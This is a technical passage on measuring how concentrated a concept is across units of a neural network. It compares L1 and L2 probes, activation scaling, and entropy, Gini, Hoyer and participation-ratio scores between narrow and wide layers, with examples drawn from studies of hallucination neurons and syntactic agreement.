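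In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) looked for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each of seven models, they took the top 1% of residual stream coordinates across all layers, which came to between 675 and 1,310 units. Using a percentage helps when measuring overlap, because two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's units share on average 1% of their members, whatever the size of the model. With a fixed number of units, the overlap expected by chance would be larger in a smaller model.

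Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) also used this property in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. Reward models score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. In reward models of six sizes from two families, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons most active on data about helpfulness and the 10% most active on data about harmlessness. Nearly half of the neurons in each set were also in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

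Selecting the same percentage of units in two models doesn't guarantee that those units are equally important. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set the selected units to zero, accuracy on grammar fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, where 1% is 870 units, but by only 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where 1% is 1,228 units. The researchers repeated their main analyses with 0.5% and 5% of units, which shows that the results don't depend on the exact percentage but doesn't test whether the same percentage is appropriate for every model.

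The choice of percentage can greatly affect the result. *RACE* (2026) switched off between 0.1% and 1% of the neurons in every layer of Qwen3-4B, choosing those most involved in writing code. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 84% with no neurons switched off to 76% at 0.25%, 40% at 0.5% and 1% at 1%. Two models could therefore look very different at 0.5% and nearly identical at 0.1% or 1%.

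In their work on false answers, Derogar Odolou and colleagues used three conventions for how many neurons to select: 1% of all MLP neurons, 1% of each layer, and as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. They also tried a range of numbers, and on TriviaQA the best results came with 256 neurons in two models and 512 in the third. Those are 0.05% to 0.11% of each network's neurons, so all three conventions included many neurons that didn't help. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers leave comparisons across sizes to future work.

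A study that has to fix a budget can run the comparison both ways. Suppose a probe uses 16 neurons in a layer of 2,048. In a layer of 16,384, one would test 16 neurons and also 128, which is the same share. If both models represent the concept equally well overall, there are three possible results:

- The larger model is more accurate even with 16 neurons. The concept is then more concentrated there by both number and share.
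- The larger model is less accurate even with 128 neurons. The concept is then less concentrated there by both.
- The larger model is less accurate with 16 neurons and more accurate with 128. The two scores then disagree, and the growth exponent at that accuracy is between 0 and 1.

### Hallucination neurons as shares and as numbers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six language models for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They trained an L1 probe on all the MLP neurons in each model and reported the selected neurons in parts per thousand. The models' published layer counts and widths make it possible to convert these shares into approximate numbers:

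| Model | MLP neurons | Selected, per thousand | Number selected | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 348,160 | 0.10 | 35 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,333,248 | 0.18 | 240 | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 0.02 | 9 | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2,293,760 | 0.01 | 23 | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 458,752 | 0.35 | 161 | 78% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1,310,720 | 0.01 | 13 | 81% |

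From the smaller to the larger Llama model, the share halves while the number rises about 2.5-fold. But the shares have only two decimal places, so 0.02 could mean 7 to 11 neurons in the smaller model, and 0.01 could mean 11 to 34 in the larger one. These ranges are compatible with any growth exponent from 0 to 1, so they don't show whether the number or the share stayed constant.

Rounding doesn't affect the direction of the change in the other two families. In Gemma, both the number and the share of selected neurons rise with model size, and the number grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power of about 1.4. In Mistral, both fall steeply. Gao and colleagues correctly note that the selected neurons are a tiny fraction of every model, but neither the number nor the share has a consistent trend with size across families.

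Differences in how Gao and colleagues fitted the probes could explain much of this. The strength of an L1 penalty determines how many neurons a probe keeps, and they chose it separately for each model to maximize the probe's accuracy at detecting hallucinations plus the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The TriviaQA accuracy depends on how robust a model is to losing neurons, which may change with size. The probes also differ in accuracy, so the table doesn't show how many neurons a probe would need in each model to perform equally well.

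Cavus and colleagues, who question whether such probes identify a unique set of neurons, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B with a fixed penalty and different labelling. On TriviaQA, their probe kept 9 neurons (0.026 per thousand), compared with about 35 in the original study. Width and depth can't explain this fourfold difference, because both results come from the same model.

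## Training probes whose weights can be compared

Researchers can compute entropy, the Gini index and the effective number of units from the weights of a probe trained on the whole layer. These weights depend on how the probe is trained as well as on the layer, so two equally accurate probes of the same 16,384-unit layer can give effective numbers of 8 and 1,024. Before computing any score, researchers therefore have to decide how to scale the activations, which penalty to use, how strong to make it and how many texts to train on.

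### Putting all units on the same scale

A unit with activations ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the probe's output. Suppose two units are equally informative about French, but one has activations 100 times larger than the other's. A probe without a penalty puts 99% of its total weight on the unit with the small activations, so French appears to depend on one unit instead of two.

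The scale of a unit's activations is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU layer, doubling a unit's input weights and bias while halving its output weights doubles its activations but leaves the network's output unchanged.

The usual remedy is to standardise the activations before training by subtracting each unit's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, rescaling the weights afterwards gives a different result. Units with small activations need large weights, so the penalty makes the probe rely more on units with large activations.

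Standardising a unit that almost never fires can let a single text strongly affect the probe. If a unit fires on one text in 10,000, its standardised activation on that text is about 100. It's safer to give such units a weight of zero, using the same firing-rate cut-off in both layers, and still count them in the width.

In their study of hallucination neurons, Cavus and colleagues used each neuron's normalised contribution to the layer's output to the residual stream as a probe input. This also removes the arbitrary scale. But a neuron's share of the output tends to be smaller in a wider layer, so the probe needs larger weights there. The same penalty therefore restricts the probe more in a wider layer, unless the shares are standardised too.

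### How L1 and L2 penalties treat copies

A penalty is a term added to the prediction error to keep the weights small. Training then minimises the error plus λ times the penalty, where λ is the penalty's strength. The L2 penalty, used in ridge regression, is the sum of the squared weights. The L1 penalty, used in the lasso, is the sum of their absolute values.

Suppose a layer contains *c* identical copies of an informative unit. The probe's output depends only on their total weight *W*, so the prediction error is the same however *W* is divided among them. The penalty alone determines the split. Under L2, putting everything on one copy costs *W*², while an even split costs

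*c* × (*W*/*c*)² = *W*²/*c*.

The L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly, so each copy gets 1/*c* of it. The L1 penalty is *W* for every split, as long as no copy's weight has the opposite sign. Zou and Hastie (2005) proved both results for linear regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. In practice, L1 tends to keep one of several similar inputs and ignore the rest, according to Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*.

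In the running example, copying turns 8 informative units out of 128 into 1,024 out of 16,384. If the L1 probe keeps one copy of each original unit, and irrelevant units get no weight, the results are:

| Layer | Penalty | Non-zero weights | Effective number of units | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | L1 or L2 | 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Copied | L2 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.94 |
| Copied | L1 | 8 | 8 | 0.9995 |
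| Padded | L1 or L2 | 8 | 8 | 0.9995 |

The copied layer looks copied when the probe is trained with L2 but padded when it is trained with L1, even though both probes can make the same predictions. This is because the L1 result is close to the number of sufficient units, while the L2 result is close to the number of carrying units. An L1 probe in one network therefore can't be meaningfully compared with an L2 probe in another.

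Units in real networks are more often similar than identical. Zou and Hastie proved that, in regression with an L2 penalty of strength λ₂, if two standardised inputs have correlation ρ and weights of the same sign, the weights differ by at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂ times a constant that depends on the labels. The square root is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, 0.45 for 0.9 and 0.77 for 0.7. The bound therefore loosens quickly as the correlation falls.

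### Why a fixed penalty is not equally strong at every width

Splitting a weight *W* evenly across *c* copies of a unit reduces its L2 penalty from *W*² to *W*²/*c*, so a penalty of strength λ on *c* copies has the same effect as one of strength λ/*c* on a single unit. In a least-squares probe, a penalty that halves the weight of a single unit would leave 128 copies with 99% of the total weight they would have without it. The rule given by Friedman and colleagues, that each of *k* identical inputs gets 1/*k* of the weight that one would get alone, is exact only when the penalty is negligible.

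Spreading has a different effect. The best probe gives each of the 128 weaker units 1/√128 of the original unit's weight. The squares of these weights add up to the original square, but their absolute values add up to √128, or about 11, times the original weight. With activations scaled so that every unit has the same amount of noise, the cost of making the same predictions changes as follows:

| Penalty | After padding | After copying | After spreading |
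|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Unchanged | 128 times lower | Unchanged |
| L1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 11 times higher |

A fixed L2 penalty is therefore too weak in a wider layer that contains copies, and a fixed L1 penalty is too strong in a wider layer where the concept is spread across more neurons. Multiplying λ by the width would correct the L2 penalty if the layer contains copies, but would make it too strong if the layer is padded or the concept is spread out. The right correction depends on how the network uses its extra width, which is usually what researchers are trying to find out.

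### Choosing the penalty by validation

The practical solution is to choose the penalty separately for each layer. This means training probes with a range of strengths, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and picking the strength that gives the lowest loss on validation texts. Loss is a better criterion than accuracy because accuracy may hardly change over a wide range of strengths.

Probes with nearly the same loss can have very different weights, so it helps to compute the concentration score at every regularization strength whose validation loss is close to the lowest. If the score varies more across these strengths than between the two layers, the data don't show which layer has the concept more concentrated.

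Another option is the elastic net, which uses both penalties. Friedman and colleagues compare the three methods on data about 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia samples. L1 gave non-zero weights to at most 72 genes, L2 to all 3,571, and the elastic net to a number in between. The elastic net is reasonable for finding groups of similar units, but the score then depends on two penalty strengths instead of one.

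Durrani and colleagues used an elastic net for their four language models and chose the L1 and L2 penalty strengths separately for each model and task. For part-of-speech tagging, the L2 strength was 0.01 in BERT and 0.0001 in ELMo, which has less than a third as many units. For chunking, the larger model had the weaker L2 penalty, with a strength of 0.00001 in BERT and 0.01 in ELMo. A simple rule based on model size would therefore not have worked for both tasks.

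Their selection criterion would also be a poor choice for measuring concentration. It gave equal importance to how little the penalty reduced accuracy and how much better the probe did with the 20% of units ranked highest than with the 20% ranked lowest. The second part favours penalties that concentrate the weights. This suited their goal of ranking units, but a Gini index computed from such a probe would probably be too high.

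### When there are more units than texts

A layer of 16,384 units often has more units than the dataset has labelled texts. A linear probe can then usually classify all the training texts correctly, even if the labels are random. When it can, a logistic probe, the common kind that outputs probabilities, has no best weights without a penalty on large weights. Larger weights always bring the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the weights grow without limit.

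L1 also limits how many units a probe can use. Zou and Hastie note that with *n* examples, the lasso selects at most *n* inputs. With 1,000 texts, this limit doesn't matter in a layer of 128 units, but in a layer of 16,384 the probe can use at most 6% of the units. If the concept is spread over 1,024 units, the probe can't include them all, however weak the penalty. L2 has no such limit, but it gives irrelevant units small weights because of noise, a problem the next section deals with.

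The number of texts can affect an L1 probe well before it reaches this limit. In a study of AI-written text, Blicharz and Grunwald varied the number of texts and a parameter *C*, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. At *C* = 0.005, the probe selected none of BERT's coordinates with 500 texts, but with 7,500 it selected some for all six text generators. This is probably partly because widely used software multiplies the error summed over all texts by *C*, so adding texts makes the penalty relatively weaker. With 7,500 texts, lowering *C* to 0.002 reduced the selection to fewer than 22 coordinates.

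Ideally, researchers should therefore use several times as many texts as the wider layer has units. If that isn't possible, they can repeat the measurement with half the texts. If the score then changes substantially in the wide layer but not in the narrow one, it is unreliable for comparing the two layers.

### Five diagnostics for hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues had far more units than examples, with 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and at most 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). They asked the model each question ten times and kept only those it always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. The L1 probes predicted wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open.

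They then proposed five diagnostics to test whether the model represents a concept in the few neurons such a probe selects. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of neurons as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
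| Overlap between selections on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also ranked highest by an L2 probe | Less than 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Effect of scaling the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No greater effect | See below | Not tested in this model | Not tested |
| Overlap between the three question sets | Near zero | 0.29 with BioASQ | 0 with NQ-Open | 0.08 with TriviaQA |

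They describe the thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled limits. It would also help to know how many randomly chosen neurons correlate above 0.7 with another neuron. If most do, the first diagnostic reflects the network more than the selected neurons.

The researchers conclude that L1 selects representatives from clusters of correlated neurons. A comparison between question sets supports this. The NQ-Open and BioASQ probes share no neurons, but the NQ-Open probe still has an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, so different neurons evidently carry much of the same signal.

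Which neurons the probe selects matters little for a concentration score. In a layer of exact copies, L1 could find 8 sufficient units every time, and the overlap between selections could still be close to zero.

Switching off the selected neurons had little effect. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop, but switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%. Switching off the selected neurons therefore lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point more than switching off random ones, and the significance test did not compare the two.

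Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect. They selected neurons that predict wrong answers in six areas, including law, finance and computer code, and scaled their activations in three models. Setting the activations to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1. They suggest that the neurons are markers of hallucination and that the mechanism behind it is distributed and redundant. It's also possible that the neurons play no part in producing wrong answers.

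### Why weights differ from per-unit effects

Even with the right scale and penalty, a probe can give a large weight to a unit that has no information about the concept. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why, using measurements of brain activity. Its simplest example, applied to a network layer, has two units. The first unit's activation is the sum of a French signal and the length of the text, and the second unit's activation measures only length. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the French signal, so the best probe gives them equally large weights, 1 and −1, even though the second unit has no information about French.

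The irrelevant unit can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, one measurement's correlation with the label is 0.83 and the other's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first because this cancels noise they share. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

To correct for this, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each measurement reflects the signal. For a probe with output *s*, the value for unit *i* is

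*e*ᵢ = Cov(*a*ᵢ, *s*) / Var(*s*),

where *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation. In the last example, this gives zero for the irrelevant measurement. For a least-squares probe without a penalty, the values are proportional to the gap between each unit's average activation with and without the concept, so one can compute these per-unit effects without training a probe at all.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels, each containing a signal, a stronger distractor and noise. They compared several scores with the true strength of the signal in each channel:

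| Score for each channel | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weight, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weight, L1 | 0.65 |
| Classifier weight, L2 | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance with the label, or converted weight | 0.96–0.99 |

Penalties made the weights more accurate in this simulation but didn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that a classifier may have few non-zero weights when the signal it extracts is present in many channels, and many non-zero weights when the signal is present in only one.

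Noise cancelling affects comparisons across widths because a wider layer has more units that a probe can use for it. Suppose only one unit responds to French, and its noise also appears in every other unit, along with an equal amount of independent noise. The best probe gives the French unit a weight of 1 and each of the others −1/*d*, where *d* is the width. At either width, about half the total weight is then on units that don't respond to French. The entropy-based effective number of units is 22 in a layer of 128 and 256 in a layer of 16,384, although French affects only one unit in each. An accuracy-versus-*k* curve has a similar problem, because the probe needs the other units to reach its full accuracy. Only the per-unit effects show that one unit responds to French.

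Per-unit effects are better for measuring how much of a layer responds to a concept, because they need no penalty and the effect of one unit doesn't depend on which other units are in the layer. Weights and accuracy curves are better for choosing which units a detector should read.

Shares of per-unit effects, like shares of weights, can't distinguish copying from spreading. They also reflect anything that happens to accompany the concept in the texts.

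Covariance did better than correlation in the simulation because the distractor lowered the correlation in some channels that contained the signal. But covariance depends on the size of a unit's activations, which is partly arbitrary in a neural network. Dividing each unit's gap by the standard deviation of the unit's activations measures how well the unit separates French from other texts. Multiplying the gap by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector measures how much the unit's contribution to the residual stream changes. Both methods remove the arbitrary scale, but they can rank units differently, so a comparison between layers has to use the same method for both.

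## Computing entropy, Gini and effective number from the weights

Once two probes have comparable weights, a concentration score reduces each list of weights to one number. Every such score changes under padding, copying or both, though different scores change by different amounts. In wide layers, thousands of irrelevant units also get small random weights, which together can add up to more than the weights of the few units that matter. Narrow layers hardly have this problem.

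### From weights to shares

Every score below starts by turning the weights into shares that add up to 1. There are two ways to do this:

*p*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ| / Σ|*w*ⱼ| (absolute shares) or *p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ² / Σ*w*ⱼ² (squared shares).

Absolute and squared shares both ignore the sign of a weight and the overall size of the weights. They agree only when all non-zero weights have the same magnitude. Suppose a probe uses eight units, one with weight 3 and seven with weight 1. The large weight has an absolute share of 30% and a squared share of 56%. The two effective numbers defined below are 7.2 and 6.3 with absolute shares, and 4.6 and 2.9 with squared shares. These values differ by up to a factor of 2.5, so a study that reports "the effective number of units" is ambiguous unless it says which shares it used.

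When units are standardised and their noise is independent, a unit's squared share is its share of the squared distance between French and other texts. This is because the best probe weights each unit in proportion to its gap between the two groups, and the squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps. The relationship no longer holds if the noise is correlated.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) prefer absolute values to squares because squaring gives outliers too much importance. They measure the activations of sparse autoencoder latents, where an L1 penalty limits the sum of absolute values, so each latent's share can be read as its part of a limited total. This interpretation doesn't apply to a probe trained with an L2 penalty, which doesn't penalize the sum of absolute values.

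The effective number based on squared shares (the participation ratio) can fall when the weights become more equal. With weights of 0.3, 1 and 2, for example, moving 0.01 from the middle weight to the smallest lowers it from 1.523 to 1.518, because the transfer reduces the sum of squares and so raises the share of the largest weight. Hurley and Rickard use this example to show that the reciprocal of this effective number fails their Robin Hood criterion. The effect is tiny here, and it matters much less than the sensitivity to noise discussed below, which favours squared shares.

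### The formulas

The last column gives each score for *m* equal weights and *d* − *m* zeros, where both kinds of shares give the same result.

| Score | Formula | With *m* equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, *H* | −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ | log *m* |
| Normalised entropy | *H* / log *d* | log *m* / log *d* |
| Effective number from entropy | exp(*H*) | *m* |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ² | *m* |
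| Gini index | 1 − (2/*d*) Σ *p*₍ₖ₎(*d* − *k* + ½), with shares sorted from smallest (*k* = 1) to largest (*k* = *d*) | 1 − *m*/*d* |
| Hoyer measure | (√*d* − Σ\|*w*ᵢ\| / √Σ*w*ᵢ²) / (√*d* − 1) | (√*d* − √*m*) / (√*d* − 1) |
| Top 5% | Sum of the largest 5% of shares | 1 if *m* is at most 0.05*d*, otherwise 0.05*d*/*m* |

High values of the Gini index, the Hoyer measure and the top 5% mean that the concept is concentrated, while high values of the other measures mean that it is spread out.

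The Hoyer measure depends only on the participation ratio and the width. The fraction in its numerator is the square root of the participation ratio for absolute shares, and the rest of the formula uses the width to rescale that square root to run from 0 to 1.

Both effective numbers are Hill numbers, which Bereska and colleagues write as

(Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)).

The order *q* determines how much small shares count. Order 0 counts every non-zero weight equally, and order 2 is the participation ratio. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but its limit there is exp(*H*). As *q* grows without bound, the effective number approaches one over the largest share. In one MLP layer of Pythia 70M, Bereska and colleagues found an effective number of about 21,000 at order 0, which counts every active latent, but only 5,600 at order 1, because many latents were rarely active.

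### The running example

The table shows the results of these formulas for the narrow layer of 128 units and the wide layers of 16,384 units. The copied layer's probe uses an L2 penalty.

| Score | Narrow layer | After padding | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Gini index | 0.94 | 0.9995 | 0.94 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Top 5% | 75% | 100% | 80% |
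| Effective number of units | 8 | 8 | 1,024 |

Spreading gives the same values as copying.

Padding does not change the effective number, because a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy or to the sum of squares. Copying does not change the Gini index, which depends only on how the weight is divided among fractions of the units. Normalised entropy changes under both. The share held by the top 5% of units would also stay the same under copying if 5% of 128 were a whole number, but it is 6.4, and the table uses the top 6 units, which hold 75% of the weight. The Hoyer measure changes under copying, but Hurley and Rickard note that it comes close to meeting their Cloning criterion for long lists. When 6.25% of the units carry the concept, it approaches 0.75 as the layer widens, so further copying of the 16,384-unit layer would hardly change it. It falls from 0.82 at 128 units to 0.76 at 16,384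 because 128 units is still a short list.

With equal weights, the effective number divided by the width equals 1 minus the Gini index. Readers can therefore calculate either kind of score if a study reports the effective number and the width.

### Why dividing by log *d* does not remove the effect of width

Normalised entropy seems a natural choice for comparing layers because it always runs from 0 to 1. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of neurons, explicitly to make their score independent of that number. They trained small networks with 5 to 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits and measured each neuron's contribution to accuracy with Shapley values. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy from switching it back on after a random selection of other neurons. They squared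 these contributions, turned them into shares and computed the normalised entropy of the shares.

Normalised entropy fell as the networks grew, and it fell more in networks trained with L1 or L2 regularisation. Dixit and colleagues conclude that regularisation limits how much of its resources a network uses. But normalised entropy would fall with network size even if the number of contributing neurons stayed the same. Five equally important neurons give a score of 1 in a network of 5 neurons and 0.30 in a network of 200.

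What division by log *d* does fix is the maximum. If all neurons contribute equally, the score is 1 at every width, and if one neuron does everything, it is 0 at every width. Between these extremes, the score stays the same only if the effective number grows as a particular power of the width. Normalised entropy *M* and the entropy-based effective number are related by

effective number = *d*^*M*.

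In the running example, *M* is 0.43 in the layer of 128 units, where French depends on an effective 8 units. For *M* to be 0.43 in the layer of 16,384 units, French would have to depend on an effective 64, because 16,384 is 128² and 64 is 8². In general, *M* stays the same only if the effective number grows in proportion to the width raised to the power *M*. A concept on two units of the narrow layer would have to use four in the wide layer, while one on 64 units would have to use 4,096. There is no obvious reason for a trained network to spread each concept over more units at its own rate in this way.

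Readers can also use the formula to recover effective numbers from published values. Suppose a network of 50 neurons has a normalised entropy of 0.6 and a network of 200 has 0.5. The effective number is about 10 in the smaller network and 14 in the larger one, even though the larger network has the lower normalised entropy.

Comparisons at a single width don't have this problem. Dixit and colleagues found that networks without regularisation had higher scores than regularised ones of the same size, and the results of removing neurons support this. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 most important ones reduced accuracy to chance in regularised networks but only to 50% in unregularised ones. Removing the other 160 made no difference to the regularised networks. The score was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for the digit 1, which fits the idea that a more complex shape needs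 more neurons.

### How the Gini index saturates in wide layers

In a layer of 16,384 units, almost any concept that uses a small part of the layer has a Gini index close to 1. The table shows the scores for concepts on 8, 80 and 800 equally weighted units of that layer.

| Score | 8 units | 80 units | 800 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
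| Top 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Effective number | 8 | 80 | 800 |

In the wide layer, the Gini index is 0.004 lower for a concept that needs 80 units than for one that needs 8. In a layer of 128 units, it falls from 0.94 for 8 units to 0.38 for 80. Rounded to two decimal places, the index in the wide layer is 1.00 for both concepts, although one needs ten times as many units as the other.

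The last decimals of the Gini index still contain the information. Multiplying 1 minus the index by the width recovers 8, 80 and 800, as in the conversion that Adajar and colleagues proposed for industries. A published value needs enough decimals for this to work, because in a layer of 16,384 units, each 0.001 of the index corresponds to about 16 units.

The reciprocal of the participation ratio, which some studies report instead, has the opposite weakness, because its values are hard to tell apart when the number of units is large. It is 0.125 for 8 units and 0.0125 for 80, but 0.00195 for 512 and 0.00098 for 1,024. When Hurley and Rickard drew lists of zeros and ones and gradually raised the proportion of zeros, this score hardly changed until the lists were almost entirely zeros. Plotting the effective number on a logarithmic axis avoids both weaknesses, because doubling the number of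 units always moves it by the same distance.

The Gini index can also differ between equally simple representations just because their lists have different lengths. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) uses it for the reverse question, how few concepts one node of an image classifier depends on. Its four main datasets have between 15 and 226 concepts. A node that depends equally on four concepts has a Gini index of 0.73 if there are 15 concepts in total and 0.98 if there are 226. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same dataset, but a higher value on a dataset with more concepts isn't evidence that its nodes are simpler.

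The share held by the top 5% of units is 100% for any concept that uses fewer than 819 units of a 16,384-unit layer, so it cannot distinguish between such concepts. The limit is higher when units are ranked across a whole network. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures how the MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. It scores each element by the share of the squared response held by the top 5% of all 147,456 neurons. That is 7,373 neurons, more than the 6,144 in any one layer, so a response confined to ten neurons and one spread equally over a whole layer would both score 100%.

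This matters less in Wilam's study, which compares checkpoints of one model during training, so the number of neurons is constant. Real responses are also uneven enough that the score is unlikely to reach 100%. But the score then partly measures how much of the response lies in the long tail of weakly responding neurons, and some of that tail is noise.

### Small random weights in a wide layer

So far, all irrelevant units have had a weight of exactly zero. A probe trained on a limited number of texts gives them small random weights instead, unless an L1 penalty removes them. Each of these weights may be negligible, but their total grows with the width.

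Suppose the 8 informative units each have a squared weight of 1/8, for a total of 1. Every other unit has a normally distributed random weight with an expected square of 0.0001. In the layer of 128 units, the 120 irrelevant units have a total squared weight of about 0.012, or 1.2% of the informative units' total. In the padded layer, the 16,376 irrelevant units have a total of about 1.64, which is more than the informative units' total.

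The participation ratio is the square of the sum of squared weights, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. In the padded layer, the squared weights add up to 2.64. The fourth powers of the informative weights add up to 8 × (1/8)² = 0.125, and the noise adds only about 0.0005. The participation ratio is 2.64²/0.1255, or about 55, compared with 8 without the noise. Nearly all of the increase comes from the numerator, because the noise barely changes the denominator.

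The entropy-based number rises much further, to about 1,100, because entropy gives small shares more influence. The noise makes up 62% of the total squared weight and is spread over more than 16,000 units. The table shows the approximate effect on each score.

| Score | Narrow, no noise | Narrow, noise | Padded, no noise | Padded, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio, squared shares | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 55 |
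| Effective number from entropy, squared shares | 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 1,100 |
| Participation ratio, absolute shares | 8 | 14 | 8 | 6,800 |
| Effective number from entropy, absolute shares | 8 | 26 | 8 | 11,700 |
| Normalised entropy, squared shares | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Gini index, squared shares | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.9995 | 0.77 |
| Gini index, absolute shares | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.9995 | 0.43 |
| Top 5%, squared shares | 75% | 74% | 100% | 55% |

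With this much noise, the padded layer's entropy is close to that of the copied layer, which has a normalised entropy of 0.71 and an effective number of 1,024. A reader relying on entropy could easily conclude that the wide network has about a thousand French units when it has eight.

Noise also reverses the effect of padding on the Gini index. With absolute shares, padding now lowers the index from 0.78 to 0.43, so French looks much less concentrated instead of more. Hurley and Rickard consider it an advantage that the Gini index gives small entries more influence than large ones, so that large entries don't mask them. That is reasonable when every entry is meaningful, but in a probe on 16,384 units, most of the small entries may be noise.

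Absolute shares are far more sensitive to small weights than squared shares are, because squaring shrinks small weights relative to large ones. Here an informative weight is 35 times the typical size of a random one, but 1,250 times after squaring. For a probe without an L1 penalty, this seems reason enough to prefer squared shares in any comparison involving a wide layer.

Noise with an expected square of 0.0001 isn't unusually high. If the weights are the per-unit effects in the running example, the squared gaps add up to 8, and with *n* texts of each kind, the squared standard error of each gap is about 2/*n*. Dividing that error by 8 gives 0.0001 when *n* = 2,500, which is more text than many probing studies use. Keeping the total noise at 1% of the signal would take about 3,000 texts of each kind for the narrow layer and about 410,000 for the wide one, because the amount of text needed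 grows in proportion to the width.

### Reducing the effect of noise

Higher-order effective numbers give less influence to small shares. In the noisy padded layer, the Hill number falls from 55 at order 2 to 34 at order 3. It approaches 21 at infinite order, still well above 8, because the random weights still count toward the total used to compute the shares. High orders also discount real but weaker units. For the probe with one weight of 3 and seven of 1, the squared shares give an effective number of 4.6 at order 1 and 1.8 at infinite order. Order 2 is a sensible default, but it helps to report order 1 as well, since a large gap between the two indicates a long tail of small weights.

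**Thresholds** remove small weights before the shares are computed, which also removes their noise from the total. The standard error of each weight is a natural unit for the cut-off. In the noisy padded layer, a cut-off of three standard errors removes all but about 44 of the 16,376 random weights and lowers the participation ratio to 8.8. A wider layer is more likely to contain a large random weight, so the cut-off should rise slowly with width. A cut-off of √(2 log *d*) standard errors, which is 3.1 for 128 units and 4.4 for 16,384, leaves fewer than one random weight on average in either layer.

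A threshold can also remove real units. If French is spread over 1,024 units with the same total signal, each has a true weight of about 3.1 standard errors. A cut-off of 4.4 would remove about 90% of them, and French would seem to depend on roughly a hundred units. Hurley and Rickard object to counting entries above a threshold because the result depends so much on the threshold chosen, so it makes sense to compute the score at several cut-offs. If the score hardly changes between 3 and 5 standard errors, as it would after padding, the choice doesn't matter. If it falls steeply, the layer probably has many weak informative units, and more texts are needed to count them.

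Using more texts reduces the noise, and the rate at which the score changes shows how much noise remains. Doubling the texts in the example halves the total noise, which lowers the participation ratio from 55 to 26 in the padded layer but only from 8.2 to 8.1 in the narrow one. The noise-free score can be estimated by extrapolation, because the square root of the participation ratio is roughly a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of texts. For the padded layer, doubling the second square root (5.14) and subtracting the first (7.45) gives about 2.8, which squares to about 8. This works well for a few strong units, but after spreading, the same calculation would give about 1,500 instead of 1,024.

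**The bootstrap** shows how uncertain a score is. Each round draws a new set of texts from the original set, with replacement, retrains the probe and recomputes the score. The spread of the scores over many rounds gives an interval. However, the bootstrap adds to the upward bias from noise, because each resampled probe's weights contain the original probe's noise plus new noise, with about twice the variance in total. In the padded layer, the resampled participation ratios would be around 140, although the original estimate is 55 and the true value is 8. An interval entirely above the original estimate is therefore a clear sign that noise dominates the score.

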